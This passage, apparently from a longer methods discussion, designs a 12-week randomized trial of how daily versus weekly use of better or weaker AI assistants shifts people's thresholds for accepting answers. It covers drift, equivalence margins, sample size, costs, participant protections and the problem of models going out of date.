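People's standards may also change during the trial for reasons unrelated to their assigned assistant. Suppose news about better models makes everyone reject 1.7 percentage points more of the saved answers each month, and three months of daily use lowers rejections by 3 points relative to weekly use. After three months, weekly users reject 5.1 points more than at the start, and daily users reject 2.1 points more. Without a comparison arm, researchers would conclude that daily users had become stricter. Subtracting the weekly arm's change from the daily arm's removes the shared 5.1-point rise and leaves the 3-point drop caused by daily use.

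Comparing the arms removes the effect of drift only if all arms experience the same drift, so the researchers should enroll people in every arm during the same weeks. If they filled the daily arm in January and the weekly arm in April, the difference between the arms would include three months of drift. It would also help to ask participants which other assistants they have tried, since daily users might follow AI news more closely.

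### A concrete trial

The following design would use people who do similar office work, such as bookkeepers, and give all of them the same realistic but invented task each weekday for 12 weeks.

| Arm | How participants do the five weekly tasks |
|---|---|
| Daily, better assistant | All five with the better assistant |
| Weekly, better assistant | One with the better assistant, four alone |
| Daily, weaker assistant | All five with the weaker assistant |
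| No assistant | All five alone |

Both assistants stay unchanged throughout the trial, with fixed instructions and limits on answer length. They should differ in accuracy but not in manner, because people may get used to warmth and to errors at different speeds. Before the trial, specialists audit both assistants on the planned tasks. They might find serious errors in 4% of the better assistant's answers and 16% of the weaker one's.

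Comparing the weaker assistant with the better one helps to show why standards change. If using any assistant makes people less demanding, thresholds should fall in both daily arms. If people instead adapt to the quality they receive, thresholds should fall further with the weaker assistant and might rise with the better one.

METR's experience suggests that some people will refuse to risk 12 weeks without an assistant. Researchers can ask about this before assignment and randomly assign those who refuse to one of the other three arms. The comparison with the no-assistant arm then includes only people who were willing to join it.

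Participants take the saved-answer test in weeks 0, 4, 12 and 14, with 20 good and 20 bad answers each time. After the week 12 test, a random half of each daily arm stops using an assistant for two weeks while the other half continues. The week 14 test shows whether standards recover. Pooling the two daily arms makes this comparison as large as the main one.

Participants decide whether they would send each answer as it stands. The primary outcome is their criterion (c) for accepting answers in week 12, adjusted for week 0, in the daily and weekly arms that use the better assistant. Researchers should report sensitivity (d′) alongside c whatever the main result. The secondary outcomes are satisfaction with sampled exchanges, checking of risky answers and the audited quality of finished work.

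### Making a null result informative

A trial that finds no significant difference may have been too small to detect one. Researchers can use an equivalence test to check whether the data rule out every difference large enough to matter. Before the trial, they choose a margin, which is the smallest difference that would matter. Afterward, they calculate a 90% confidence interval for the difference between the arms. If the whole interval lies between minus the margin and plus the margin, they can conclude that any difference is too small to matter.

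For this trial, a margin of 0.1 in c would be reasonable. But if 10% of people in each arm effectively follow the other arm's schedule, a true difference of 0.1 shrinks to 0.08 when people are compared by assigned arm. The margin for that comparison should therefore be 0.08, because keeping it at 0.1 would make a badly run trial more likely to appear to show that use has no effect.

The trial needs about 435 people per arm at the end to have an 80% chance of establishing equivalence when there is truly no difference. Allowing for 15% dropout, it would enroll about 510 per arm, or roughly 2,050 in total, which is about as many as Kirk and colleagues enrolled in their four-week trial.

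With 435 people per arm, the 90% interval extends about 0.045 on each side of the estimate. The trial could then produce results such as these:

- A difference of −0.02 has an interval from −0.065 to 0.025. Any effect is too small to matter by the chosen standard.
- A difference of −0.05 has an interval from −0.095 to −0.005. It extends past the margin, but the difference is not significant at the 5% level either, so the trial has not answered the question.
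- A difference of −0.10 is statistically significant, so daily users accept answers more readily than weekly users do.

Earlier null results also differ in how small an effect they can rule out. The 95% interval that Kirk and colleagues report for the effect of warmth on emotional health runs from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations, which rules out anything but a very small effect. In the trial by Akbulut and colleagues, the interval for the effect of a chatbot's memory on accepting impossible suggestions extends to about 0.2 standard deviations, so the trial could have missed an effect of the size that a trial of standards would be designed to detect.

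Even the larger design could reliably detect a difference in d′ only if it was at least 0.11. The effect of daily use on c would have to differ by about 0.15 between newcomers and experienced users to be reliably detected. The comparison of daily and weekly use could also miss an eventual shift of 0.1, since only about half of it would appear by week 12.

### Cost

Sixty sessions of 20 minutes take 20 hours, and four tests take about an hour each. At the $20 an hour that Akbulut and colleagues paid, each participant who finishes would cost $480, and payments to all participants would total up to $1 million. Professional bookkeepers might expect $50 an hour, which would bring the total to about $2.5 million. The specialists who prepare and score 160 pairs of saved answers would cost extra.

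A cheaper trial could keep only the daily and weekly arms with the better assistant, which would halve the payments. It could still answer the main question, but not whether an effect came from using an assistant at all or from the quality of its answers. Shortening the trial to four weeks would save slightly more than dropping the other two arms, but would be a worse choice. If people adjust slowly, the difference between daily and weekly users would be about half as large as at 12 weeks, so the trial would need roughly four times as many people.

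### Ethics

Researchers who give participants the weaker assistant are knowingly giving them wrong information, so they should warn them at enrollment and correct the assistant's errors at the end, as they would with planted errors.

The trial might also harm people by making them worse at judging answers. An independent committee could examine the week 4 results and stop any arm whose participants had become much worse at spotting errors. Kirk and colleagues gave participants a button to end a conversation and report harm. Akbulut and colleagues debriefed even people who dropped out, and let participants ask for their data to be deleted after learning the purpose of the study. A trial of standards should offer these protections, and it should pay enough to keep people but not so much that they feel unable to leave.

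### Models that go out of date

Preparing the answers, recruiting people and running the trial could easily take eight months, so newer models will probably appear before the results. A company may also withdraw a dated version before the trial ends, so researchers need either a written guarantee that it will stay available or a model they can run themselves. Kirk and colleagues ran their own copy of an openly available model, but acknowledged that it was far smaller than the leading ones.

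The results will stay useful longer if they describe the effect of answer quality rather than the effect of a particular product. By testing assistants with error rates of 4% and 16%, researchers could estimate how users' standards respond to accuracy and cautiously predict the effect of a new model with an 8% error rate. They would have little basis for predicting the effect of a model that makes serious errors in only 1% of its answers. People might stop checking such a model altogether, or might find its rare mistakes more shocking.

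Researchers could test this by enrolling a new group every year with a current frozen model, while keeping a core set of saved answers the same. Each group would need its own randomized comparison arm, because people who join in later years may arrive with different standards.
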